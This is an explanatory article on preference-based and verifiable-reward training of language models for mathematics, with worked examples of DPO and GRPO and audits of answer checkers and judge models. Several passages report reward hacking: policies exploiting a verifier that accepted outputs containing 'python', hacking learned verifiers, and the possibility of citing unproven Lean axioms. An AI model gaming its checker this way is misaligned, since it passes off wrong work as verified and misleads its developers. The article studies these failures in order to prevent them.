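# Reward hacking and label noise in preference-based training of language models on mathematics

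## How language models are trained on comparisons of mathematical solutions

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text, called tokens. It writes an answer by randomly drawing one token at a time according to these probabilities, so it can write different solutions to the same problem. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, then adjust it for particular kinds of work. For mathematics, the model usually writes several solutions to a problem, an automatic check labels each one right or wrong, and a training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make solutions like the right ones more probable.

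This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model being trained is the *policy*, the label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) is the *reward*, and whatever produces the label is the *verifier*. The verifier is often a short program that compares final answers, and sometimes a proof checker or a second language model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method popular. It describes a model trained this way, without first imitating any worked solutions, whose accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

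All of the learning signal comes from the labels, which are often wrong. Sometimes the errors only add noise, but sometimes the policy learns to write solutions that are wrongly labeled "right", which is a different and usually worse problem.

### One problem, eight solutions

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) quotes a typical problem from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many clips did she sell altogether? The *reference answer*, the one the dataset lists as correct, is 72.

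Suppose a weak policy writes eight solutions. Two add 48 and 24 to get 72. Three stop at 24, the figure for May alone, and the other three double 48 instead of halving it and get 144. The prompt asks for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program can extract it and compare it with the correct answer, 72. The program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning before it, and labels the two solutions that end in 72 as 1 and the other six as 0.

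The training algorithm then updates the model's parameters to make the two solutions with label 1 more probable and the six with label 0 less probable. To do this, it computes the gradient of each solution's log-probability, which is the direction to move the parameters to make that solution more probable. It then repeats the process with the next batch of problems. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 solutions per problem. That is over five million labels, far more than people could supply by hand.

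The main methods differ in how they turn the labels into weights on those directions.

### DPO: a pair of solutions

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of solutions. From the eight solutions, a developer takes one with label 1, the *chosen* solution, and one with label 0, the *rejected* solution. Two right and six wrong solutions allow twelve such pairs, and training may use only a few of them.

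Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed the method for human preferences between chatbot answers. The older procedure trained a separate reward model on those preferences and then ran reinforcement learning against it. DPO replaces both stages with one loss, a number that training tries to make small. For one pair it is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

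Here x is the problem, y_c the chosen solution and y_r the rejected one. π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes solution y given x, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The *reference model* π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy, usually from before this round of training, and is unrelated to the reference answer. Each logarithm therefore measures how much more or less probable a solution has become since training began. Multiplied by β, this logarithm acts as an implicit reward that the policy assigns to the solution.

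At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Pang and colleagues used β = 0.1 on GSM8K. With that value, if training raises the log-probability of the chosen solution by 10 and lowers that of the rejected one by 10, the implicit rewards become +1 and −1, their difference is 2, and the loss falls to 0.13.

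The gradient of this loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen solution up and that of the rejected solution down, with the same weight on both. The weight is β times σ(implicit reward of the rejected solution minus that of the chosen one). The σ factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.12 after the shift just described, so it shrinks as the policy learns to separate the two solutions. With β = 0.5, the same shift would have reduced it to about 0.00005. A larger β therefore makes the updates shrink sooner and keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

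Two properties of the loss matter when labels can be wrong. First, it depends only on the gap between the two solutions, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Pang and colleagues observed a falling chosen probability when they ran plain DPO on GSM8K. Second, the loss gives the most weight to pairs in which the policy ranks the rejected solution above the chosen one. With correct labels, this concentrates training on what the policy has yet to learn. But if a mistake has swapped the labels, the loss pushes a policy that already ranks the sound solution higher especially hard towards the other one.

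### GRPO: a group of solutions

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps all eight solutions together. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), as a cheaper form of an established algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. The older algorithm trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group in its place. Each solution i gets an *advantage*:

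$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where r_i is the solution's reward, G the number of solutions in the group and std the standard deviation of their rewards. For Natalia's clips the rewards are two ones and six zeros. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right solution has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

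The algorithm then raises or lowers the probability of every token in a solution according to that solution's advantage. A correct first step in a solution that ends in 144 therefore becomes less probable along with the rest of the solution. Clipping and a penalty on the distance from a reference model both limit the update. Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability much further once it has changed by more than a set factor since sampling, and the penalty plays a role similar to that of β in DPO. *DeepSeekMath* sampled groups of 64 solutions per problem, while *DeepSeek-R1* sampled groups of 16.

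Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, and without the terms that restrain the update, the update equals the average gradient of the right solutions minus the average gradient of the wrong ones, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. This multiplier is 0.43 when two solutions out of eight are right and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when four are. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, it is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem in that step. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of some 215,000 problems with measured solve rates.

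Dr. GRPO, a popular variant, leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which squares this multiplier. A problem with one right solution in eight then gets 44% of the update of an evenly split problem, compared with 66% under GRPO. The division therefore shifts weight towards problems that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. DAPO, another popular variant, discards groups whose solutions are all right or all wrong, since they produce no update, and samples more problems to fill the batch.

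### Why both compare solutions to the same problem

The reward for a single solution depends on both the quality of the solution and the difficulty of the problem. A careless solution to an easy problem may receive a 1, while a careful attempt at a hard problem may receive a 0 because of a single slip. Comparing two solutions to the same problem holds the difficulty fixed.

GRPO explicitly compares solutions to the same problem by subtracting the group mean. In DPO, the need for such comparisons follows from the derivation. Rafailov and colleagues start with the objective of maximizing reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the reference model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each solution by exp(reward / β), then divides by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the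 log-ratio in the loss, plus a term that comes from the constant. Computing the constant would require summing over every text the model could write. However, the constant is the same for all solutions to one problem, so its term cancels when one implicit reward is subtracted from another, but it would not cancel between solutions to different problems.

The two methods are closely related for this reason. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites the GRPO objective as a contrast over all right–wrong pairs in a group, such as all twelve pairs in the Natalia's clips example. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, the gradients of DPO and a form of GRPO combine the same differences (right solution minus wrong solution) with different positive weights. Neither method can learn from the eight solutions if they all carry the same label, because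 DPO has no pair to form and every GRPO advantage is zero.

When the solutions are sampled seems to matter more than which of the two losses is used. The original form of DPO is *offline*. Developers sample and label the solutions once, and the policy trains on that fixed set even as the solutions it would now write become less like those in the set. GRPO is normally *online*, with new solutions sampled from the current policy at every step. Iterative DPO is between the two, because the updated policy writes new solutions after each round of training, the verifier labels them, and the next round trains on the new pairs. Pang and colleagues follow this procedure and use the previous round's model as the reference model.

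Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how much fresh samples improve accuracy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems under each regime and measured its accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 test problems. The untrained model scored 47.4%, and offline DPO raised this to 53.7%. Online DPO, GRPO and two versions of DPO that refreshed the sampling model only every 10 or 100 steps all scored between 57.2% and 58.9%, with standard errors of a little over one point. The differences within that range give no good reason to prefer one loss, but the improvement over offline DPO is a reason to keep sampling during training. The verifier must then keep labelling new solutions.

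### False positives, false negatives and Youden's J

A solution's *true reward* is the label it should get, and its *observed reward* is the label the verifier gives it. Training uses only the observed reward. A *false positive* is a wrong solution that the verifier labels correct, and a *false negative* is a correct solution that it labels wrong.

Because these methods score each solution relative to the others in its group, one wrong label changes every advantage in the group. If the verifier wrongly accepts one of the solutions that end in 144, the group has three rewards of 1 instead of two. That solution's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, the two correct solutions fall from +1.73 to +1.29, and the remaining solutions fall from −0.58 to −0.77. If the verifier instead wrongly rejects one of the two correct solutions, that solution's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38, and training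 pushes the policy away from it.

Over many solutions, the false-positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right solutions that it rejects. *Youden's J* combines them:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A verifier that accepts 90 of 100 right solutions and 6 of 100 wrong ones has a false-negative rate of 10%, a false-positive rate of 6%, and J = 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0 a verifier accepts right and wrong solutions equally often, and below zero it accepts wrong solutions more often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that if errors depend only on whether a solution is right, the average observed reward of right solutions exceeds that of wrong solutions by exactly J. Training relies on this difference, which in the example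 shrinks from 1 to 0.84. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that for such errors the sign of J determines whether the policy improves or gets worse.

J alone does not determine what share of the rewarded solutions are right, because that share also depends on how often the policy solves the problem. If the same verifier checks 1,000 solutions to a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, it accepts 45 of the 50 right solutions and 57 of the 950 wrong ones. More than half of the rewarded solutions are then wrong, although J is still 0.84.

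### Where wrong labels come from

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) divides the sources of label error into wrong reference answers and faulty comparisons with the reference. In practice, it helps to split the comparison further into extracting the model's answer and judging whether it matches the reference.

A wrong reference answer can produce both kinds of error at once. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found a problem in the SVAMP dataset that describes 14 bags holding equal numbers of cookies, 28 in all, and asks for the number of bags. The dataset lists the answer as 2 instead of 14. A verifier that uses this answer key rejects every solution that correctly answers 14 and accepts those that divide 28 by 14 to get 2.

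Extraction errors are more trivial. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four widely used answer checkers on rewritten forms of the reference answer that were correct by construction. In one common configuration, most wrongful rejections came from whitespace and punctuation. For example, the checker accepted an expression but rejected it when a full stop was added.

The judgement can also be wrong. One of Xin's four checkers compares numbers with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. In Xin's tests, it rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more.

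Even when a verifier compares final answers without error, it does not check the reasoning. A ninth solution to Natalia's problem might claim that she sold one and a half times as many clips in May as in April, compute 72, forget to add April, and give 72 as the total. The verifier would label it correct. This is an *unsound correct solution*, one with a correct final answer but invalid reasoning. Gupta and Joshi observe that whether it counts as a false positive depends on what the designer wants the reward to measure. It is a false positive if the reward is meant to measure valid reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* deliberately placed no constraint on the reasoning, and a verifier that reads only the last line cannot impose one. Some developers add a process reward model, which scores individual steps.

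### Label noise and reward hacking

*Label noise* covers all errors in the right-or-wrong labels or in the order of a preference pair, whatever their cause. How much harm these errors do depends heavily on whether they follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *random* if its probability depends at most on whether the solution is right, and *systematic* if it also depends on the problem or on what the policy wrote. A verifier that flips one label in ten by chance makes random errors, while the full-stop rejections and the acceptance of 10,001 are systematic.

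A policy can learn to trigger a systematic verifier error without any intent to do so. Suppose all eight solutions to a hard problem are wrong, but one contains a phrase that the verifier always accepts. That solution gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38. The update makes the phrase slightly more probable, so it appears more often in later groups and earns more reward. If the verifier's errors are random, a wrong solution accepted by chance also gets +2.65, but the next one accepted has no phrase in common with it. Repeated updates therefore don't reinforce any particular phrase, and the policy can raise its average reward only by solving more problems.

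In *reward hacking*, the policy raises the observed reward by exploiting the reward's flaws, while the true reward stalls or falls. Egashira and colleagues induced it deliberately by training small models on decimal arithmetic with an otherwise accurate verifier that accepted any output containing the word "python". The models began writing Python-like code followed by made-up results, and their real accuracy fell almost to zero. Systematic false negatives did less harm in their experiments. When the verifier rejected right answers in a certain format, the policy stopped using that format and kept learning, with some delay.

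Offline training reduces the risk of reward hacking but does not remove it. A fixed set of pairs can still teach a bad habit if its labelling errors favour that habit, but the policy's new solutions are never rewarded during training. In online training they are, which also makes error rates hard to predict. Random errors occur at the same rates throughout a run, but the rates of systematic errors change with the policy, so a kind of false positive that is rare among the first solutions can become typical.

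Choosing a verifier therefore partly means choosing which errors to accept. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that rule-based programs almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected many right ones. Such programs can miss, for instance, that 180 minutes equals 3 hours. Language models used as verifiers recognised more of these equivalences, but in some training runs the policy learned to exploit these verifiers. DeepSeek had already avoided neural reward models for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* because it had seen policies hack them during large-scale training.

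## Measuring and repairing label errors before training

Before training, a developer can estimate how often the verifier is wrong by re-checking a sample of its labels. Fixing the errors found often takes little work, but it does not always make the trained model much better.

### How to audit a verifier

The sample should consist of the policy's own solutions to the training problems, because error rates depend on how answers are written and how hard the problems are. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 0.6% of correct solutions in the easiest quarter of problems and 49% in the hardest quarter.

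Suppose the policy writes one solution to each of 10,000 problems, and the verifier accepts 4,000 and rejects 6,000. The developer draws 200 solutions at random from each pile and gives them to people, or to a stronger model, without showing the verifier's labels. The re-check finds 4 wrong solutions among the accepted ones and 30 right solutions among the rejected ones. Scaling each result up to its pile gives these estimates:

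| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3,920 | 900 | 4,820 |
| Wrong | 80 | 5,100 | 5,180 |

The false-negative rate is 900 / 4,820, or 18.7%, and the false-positive rate is 80 / 5,180, or 1.5%, so J is about 0.80. Sampling accepted and rejected solutions separately ensures that each sample is large enough to study. If the verifier accepted only 5% of solutions, a plain random sample of 400 would contain about 20 accepted ones, too few to estimate false positives.

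Each estimate needs a confidence interval. The Wilson interval is a good choice because it remains reliable when errors are rare. It runs from 10.7% to 20.6% for 30 errors in 200, and from 0.8% to 5.0% for 4 in 200. Applying these intervals to the table gives a false-negative rate between roughly 14% and 24%, and a false-positive rate between roughly 0.6% and 3.8%.

Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that the labels are accurate. If 3% of accepted solutions were wrong, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample of 100 therefore shows only that the error rate is below about 3%, at 95% confidence. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so a bound of 1% requires 300 clean solutions and a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000. In a run that accepts 2.5 million solutions, a 3% error rate means 75,000 wrong rewards.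 A sample of 100 will also miss a flaw that affects one in 1,000 accepted solutions about 90% of the time, and the policy may later learn to trigger that flaw.

These calculations assume independent draws, so the example takes one solution per problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures on eight solutions to the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, 400 solutions, eight per problem, give about as much information as 85 independent ones.

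The re-check can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label solutions and compared its labels with those of two people on 1,000 examples. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the people and the model were all comparing answers with the reference, so their agreement does not show that the references were right. An audit should have someone solve at least some of the problems from scratch. Wrong or incomplete references are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi report that when *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* re-verified its dataset, 16.4% of the answers it had collected as wrong were right.

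Models find it much harder to judge an answer without a reference. When Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed the reference answer from the prompt in *VerifyBench*, the accuracy of one judge, Qwen3-32B, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. Newer models may lose less accuracy.

### What audits of rule-based checkers find

Huang and colleagues ran three popular rule-based checkers on solutions by a strong reasoning model. About 99% or more of the solutions the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 78% to 95% of the correct solutions, depending on the checker and the dataset. They missed more correct solutions on harder datasets and when stronger models wrote the solutions. In one missed case, the reference answer was π/4 and the model had written 45°.

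Xin's test on rewritten reference answers measures this weakness without re-checking solutions. Across 4,990 reference answers, the four checkers' acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two of the checkers were different settings of the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify. They accepted 53.8% and 79.9%, and disagreed on half of the rewrites. Another checker accepted 87.3% and returned no verdict on the remaining 12.7%. If a training script gives such failures a default reward of 0, they become false negatives.

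The top score of 95.2% is inflated because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answer within its stated scope, and the scope of the string-based checker that reached it excludes sets and unreduced fractions. Across all equivalent rewrites in the test, that checker accepted about 87%, and the lowest-scoring configuration accepted about 42%. None of these figures is a false-negative rate for training, because a real policy does not produce the different rewrites equally often.

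For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters write four solutions to each problem in the Big-Math dataset. They kept 226,000 solutions that contained a boxed answer but that Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, had rejected. Two language models re-checked these, and a solution counted as right only if both accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected solutions, or 38.5%, were right. A manual review of 200 of them found one mistake.

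The abstract of *TinyV* gives this figure as over 38% of all responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones. There were about a million responses in total, four for each of more than 250,000 problems. If the checker accepted most of the others, its false-negative rate was closer to 10%. The standard for a correct answer was also generous in places. The list of equivalent forms includes 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%, which a strict marker might reject.

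Differences in wording caused the most false negatives in this audit, ahead of formatting and notation. For example, when asked whether a clock that is a minute slow or one that has stopped is right more often, a model answered "stopped", and the checker rejected the answer because the reference was a full sentence. Xin's tests rewrote only the reference answers, so they could not show how often a policy's wording differs from the reference.

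### Judging models and the two VerifyBenches

Two separate benchmarks, both called VerifyBench, test language models as verifiers. The one by Yan and colleagues contains 2,000 solutions, half right and half wrong, each labelled by at least two people. With this balance, J is twice the accuracy minus 1. Math-Verify scored 67.0% (J = 0.34), and the best judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 95.9% (J = 0.92). Most of this difference comes from answers that are not plain mathematics. Math-Verify scored 85.6% on numbers, but 55.0% on multiple choice and 51.6% on text, where guessing would score 50%. Small judges also did poorly, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scoring 61.0%.

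Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 solutions on which five strong judges had split three to two. People found 709 of them wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, Math-Verify 76.0% and the best judges 87.9%. Llama-3.3-70B scored only 54.7%, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because it was one of the five judges whose disagreements defined the set. Yan and colleagues attribute the high share of wrong solutions to larger models' tendency to accept them.

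In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared general models with verifiers trained for the task, using 3,989 expert-level science and mathematics questions. On the mathematics questions, the trained verifier xVerify-8B accepted only 56% of the right solutions, while the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 92%. The trained verifier was still more accurate overall, at 81.6% compared with 78.2%. These figures imply that it accepted about 4% of the wrong solutions, while the general model accepted about 30%.

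J is therefore about 0.52 for the trained verifier and 0.62 for the general one, the opposite order from their accuracies. Accuracy favored the stricter, trained verifier because most of the mathematics solutions were wrong. The strict verifier may still be the better choice for training, since a policy can learn to exploit false positives. The general model's leniency also changed with its output limit. Its figures above were measured with a limit of 8 tokens, and when it could write up to 4,000, it accepted only 48% of the right solutions.

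Rule-based checkers reject by default, so most of their errors are false negatives. They accept an answer only if a rule connects it to the reference, so they reject correct answers in forms the programmer did not foresee. A false positive occurs only if a rule treats unequal answers as equal. A judging model has no such default and predicts a verdict from the whole text, so it can accept a wrong answer from a competent policy that looks much like a right one. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker produced no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while a judging model produced 33.6% and 16.2%.

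There are exceptions among both rule-based checkers and models. One of Xin's checkers accepted 10,001 for 10,000 because of its numerical tolerance. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that two of five rule-based checkers made more false acceptances and more false rejections than the other three. Among models, Gupta and Joshi cite AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of right ones, although the wrong solutions in that test were artificially corrupted. The type of verifier is therefore only a rough guide to its errors, and an audit has to check both accepted and rejected solutions.

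### What a proof checker certifies

Even a proof checker can produce false positives. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, and a model trained to write proofs is rewarded when the kernel accepts its proof. The kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement it is given, so a flawless proof can still be a false positive if that statement mistranslates the original problem.

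In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such defects in five Lean benchmarks. One translation included the assumption that no number smaller than N was a period, without excluding 0, which is trivially a period. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, so any conclusion could be proved from them. Other errors come from Lean's conventions. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers and division by zero gives 0, so a formula that looks right can mean something else.

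Their automatic checks produced 4,833 findings in 13 versions of the benchmarks, which contain about 10,000 problems in total. Most findings are only warnings and the versions overlap, so these figures don't give an error rate. In 398 cases the defect was mechanically proven, and half of those involve unsound axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a model could cite it instead of proving anything.

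Defects can also make a problem impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two proving models on 20 problems with proven defects, and neither model solved any. After the problems were corrected, one model solved three and the other solved two. GRPO wastes computation on impossible statements, since every attempt gets a reward of 0.

The automatic checks take little enough compute to run on every statement, but they cannot detect whether a translation captures the problem's meaning. A language model can help with that. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so people still had to review them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend forbidding axioms in problem files and using patched versions of Lean. A bug in older versions let at least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 pass without ordinary verification.

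### Cleaning up answers and references

Failures caused by formatting are the easiest to fix in rule-based checkers. In Xin's test, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures of Math-Verify's default configuration. Removing all of those failures would take a few lines of code and raise its acceptance rate from 79.9% to 98.6%.

Answer extraction needs similar care. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes a procedure that extracts the answer that follows the reasoning, parses it with Math-Verify, and accepts it if the resulting text matches the reference exactly. Otherwise, it runs Math-Verify's full comparison. The procedure also puts the reference answer in a box before parsing it, because parsing an unboxed answer can change the expression. The Skywork team calls this step crucial but gives no figure for the gain.

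Another repair is to store several accepted answers for each problem, such as both π/4 and 45°. To find these answers, a developer can group the rejected solutions by final answer and review each frequent answer once. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the 87,000 wrongly rejected solutions belonged to only 40,000 problems. A frequent answer can still be wrong. In the example of Natalia's clips, three of eight solutions gave 24, and adding that wrong answer to the list would reward all three. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Xin measured how much this repair improves accuracy after training.

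Developers can also avoid the difficulty by choosing problems with answers that are easy to check. Xu and colleagues trained one Qwen2.5-7B model on such problems and another on harder-to-check ones, using the same rule-based checker. The two models scored almost the same on MATH500 (72.6% and 72.4%), but on a test with hard-to-verify answers, the model trained on easy-to-check problems scored 53.0%, against 58.6% for the other.

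### Giving rejected answers a second check

A good rule-based checker is usually right when it accepts an answer, so a second verifier needs to examine only the rejections. Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for this purpose. It reads the problem, the reference answer and the rejected answer, and outputs "True" or "False". They trained it on 159,000 examples, some from their audit and some synthetic. Using TinyV added 6% overhead to training. A version that reasoned before giving its verdict performed about as well, but training took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

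The benefit depended heavily on the test. For Qwen2.5-7B, adding TinyV raised accuracy on the hard-to-verify test from 58.6% to 68.7%, but raised accuracy on MATH500 by only one point. Averaged over MATH500, AMC and OlympiadBench, the gain was 0.2 points for this model and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Even these results may be favourable to TinyV, because the training problems were chosen from those that had produced false negatives.

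*xVerify* (2025) describes a family of verifiers trained on long solutions that GPT-4o and people had labelled. In the paper's own tests, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, beat every other method except GPT-4o. But in the test by Yan and colleagues, the smallest model scored 82.5%, while the 3-billion-parameter version scored 90.4% and several general models scored over 90%. xVerify models give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, which saves computation and seems to make them harder to exploit.

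Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DeepScaleR dataset, checking solutions first with the rule-based Math-Verify and then with one of several models. The table shows how many of the correct solutions missed by Math-Verify each model recovered, the share of all correct solutions accepted after both checks, and the trained policy's average score on six benchmarks.

| Second check | Missed solutions recovered | Right solutions accepted | Score after training |
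|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.5% | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, not trained as a verifier | 50% | 96.8% | 57.3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the same model trained as a verifier | 58% | 97.3% | 55.6 |
| general-verifier, a different trained verifier | 80% | 98.7% | 57.0 |

The untrained model raised the score by 2.3 points and the training time by 25.7%. With xVerify-3B as the second check, the policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3% with the rule-based checker alone. Huang and colleagues also saw gains from general-verifier on two other training datasets. Scores rose by 1.9 points on mathematics benchmarks after training on Skywork-OR1, and by 3.6 points on a science test after training on general science questions. Math-Verify had missed over half of the right answers to those questions.

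### Why a more accurate verifier can add so little

The most accurate second check in the table gave no better a policy than the untrained model, and the check trained from that model improved on the rule-based checker by only 0.6 points. Part of the reason is that a second check is applied only to rejected solutions. Recovering 80% of the missed solutions instead of 50% leaves most labels unchanged, raising the share of correct solutions accepted only from 96.8% to 98.7%.

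The changed labels also affect training less than one might expect from their number. If the checker rejects some correct solutions to a problem but accepts others, the update still favours correct solutions on average, but less strongly. The most is lost when the checker rejects every correct solution in a group, because the policy then learns nothing from the problem. Xu and colleagues found that this was common early in training. The rule-based checker marked about 50% of problems as having no correct solution, while their re-check marked 35%. The gap narrowed later, so a better verifier could recover fewer problems.

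Benchmark scoring can also understate the gain. Xu and colleagues scored the three standard tests with Prime Verifier, the checker whose false negatives TinyV was built to correct, so a policy that had learned to give right answers in unusual forms would get no credit for them. The gain was ten points on the hard-to-verify test, which language models scored.

A second check can also replace false negatives with false positives. In the run with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the policy learned to exploit the verifier after about 450 steps, despite the verifier's better accuracy on fixed solutions. Accuracy on fixed solutions is still useful for ruling out bad verifiers. When Yan and colleagues trained a small model with five verifiers, those that did well on their benchmark produced clear gains, while weak ones could leave the policy worse than before training.

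A developer who adds a second check should therefore audit the answers it accepts separately from those the first check accepted. In Huang and colleagues' test on DeepScaleR, the untrained model rechecked answers that the rule-based checker had rejected, and about 30% of those it accepted were wrong. Adding them to the rule-based checker's acceptances raised the share of wrong solutions among all accepted ones only from 0.5% to 1.4%, and an audit of 200 solutions from the combined set could easily miss that increase.

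## Choosing preference pairs from sampled solutions

GRPO uses every solution in a group, so every label error reaches the update. DPO trains only on the solutions that a developer puts into pairs. Choosing pairs can filter out label errors, but it can also concentrate them, because the usual method gives extra weight to problems where accepted solutions are least reliable.

### The standard recipe

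Much later work follows Pang and colleagues' 2024 version of iterative DPO. They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K. In each round, they sampled 30 solutions to each problem from the current policy, and a program labelled a solution correct if its answer exactly matched the reference. The program then formed ten pairs per problem by matching correct solutions with incorrect ones in order, restarting either list when it ran out. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round.

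They also added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct ones, so that a problem the policy never solved could still supply pairs. In the last two rounds they raised the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.8 to 1.3. The policy was making fewer mistakes by then, and the method needs both correct and incorrect solutions.

Accuracy on the GSM8K test set rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the next three. Fresh samples helped more than extra pairs, since one round with twice as many pairs reached only 74.8%. Much of the first round's gain depended on a likelihood term that Pang and colleagues added to the loss. Plain DPO on the same pairs reached 61.8%. The model is old and its scores are low by current standards, but the method has changed little.

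### How many solutions to sample

A problem can supply a preference pair if its sampled solutions include both a right and a wrong one. If the policy solves a share p of its attempts and the labels are correct, the probability of this with N samples is 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a problem that the policy solves half the time, the probability is 50% with two samples and 97% with six. For a problem that it solves 5% of the time, the probability is just under 10% with two samples, 56% with 16 and 79% with 30. Drawing more samples therefore mostly adds hard problems to the set that can supply pairs.

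Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, measured how those extra problems affect accuracy. They trained Gemma-1.1-7B to solve problems with Python code, using 6, 12 or 30 samples per problem. In the first round, the samples covered 60%, 83% and 92.5% of the problems, respectively. After three rounds, accuracy on the MATH test set was 49.2% with 6 samples and 51.2% with either 12 or 30.

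The variety of the samples mattered about as much as their number. Over the three rounds, the share of correct solutions rose from 47% to 76%, and the solutions became more alike. Xiong and colleagues therefore drew 20 of the 30 samples from the current policy and 10 from the previous round's policy. Drawing all 30 from the current policy lowered MATH accuracy from 51.2% to 49.5%.

A developer can also vary the number of solutions sampled per problem. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) sampled up to five per problem, aiming for one right and one wrong. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on such pairs raised its GSM8K accuracy from 83.1% to 86.6%, but they tested on only 350 problems, so the gain is about 12 more problems solved.

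### Why a rare success is more often a false positive

As the earlier example with J = 0.84 illustrated, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong depends on how often the policy solves the problem. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If a verifier accepts every right solution and a share f of the wrong ones, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{(1-p)\,f}{p + (1-p)\,f}$$

The numerator is the share of all solutions that are wrong but accepted, and the denominator is the share that the verifier accepts. For example, if f = 5% and the policy solves half of 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 500 right solutions and 25 wrong ones, so about 5% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If the policy solves 5% of the attempts, the verifier accepts 50 right solutions and 47.5 wrong ones on average, so about 49% are wrong.

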